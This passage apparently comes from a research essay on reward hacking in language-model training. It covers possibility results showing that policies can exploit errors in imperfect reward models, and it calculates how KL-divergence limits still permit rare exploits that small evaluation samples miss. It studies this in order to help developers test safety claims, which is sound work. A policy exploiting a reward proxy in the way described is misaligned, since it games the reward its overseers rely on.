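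The hackability theorem and the other possibility results only show that a failure could happen, but this isn't enough reason to dismiss them, because they don't establish that reversals are small or rare. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says of its own results that small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns in practice. In the question example, however, the pass mark reverses 22% of randomly drawn pairs of policies, and the largest reversals lose almost 2 out of a possible 3. A developer therefore has to measure the size of the reversals that training can reach.

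### What a possibility result can do

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues refutes, by counterexample, the claim that a small KL divergence always prevents large gains from the proxy's errors. They infer that the success so far of training on imperfect reward models must depend on something besides the KL penalty, such as the form of the errors. Marklund and colleagues argue that failure is worth studying in the abstract because a method that looks effective in one experiment may fail under more general conditions.

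A counterexample can also show which assumption a developer needs to satisfy. In the parameter-space argument, the missing assumption is that the two gradients stay within 90° of each other during training. Nobody can compute the true gradient, but a developer can collect trusted judgements of answers from successive checkpoints and check whether quality is still rising. In the table's harmful case, the true return falls from the first step, so this check would catch the problem early if the judgements were accurate enough. It would not help with behaviour that the judges cannot evaluate.

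The same method works for safety claims about KL limits. Suppose a developer argues that a trained model cannot be much worse than the base policy because its divergence from that policy is at most 10 nats and the reward model was accurate on 5,000 of the base policy's answers. If one kind of answer makes up a share p of the base policy's answers, a policy that always writes that kind of answer has a divergence of ln(1/p). A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy that always writes an exploit found in only 1 in 22,000 of the base policy's answers. A sample of 5,000 has an 80% chance of containing no such exploit, so the developer's evidence does not support the claim.

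The developer could test more answers, and about 66,000 would give a 95% chance of including at least one of these exploits. But a policy that writes an exploit only half the time can stay within 10 nats even if the exploit makes up 1 in 1.9 billion of the base policy's answers, which is too rare to expect in any practical sample. If the developer lowers the limit to 3 nats, an exploit can reach half of the trained policy's answers only if it makes up at least 1 in 1,600 of the base policy's, and judging about 4,800 answers gives a 95% chance of including one.
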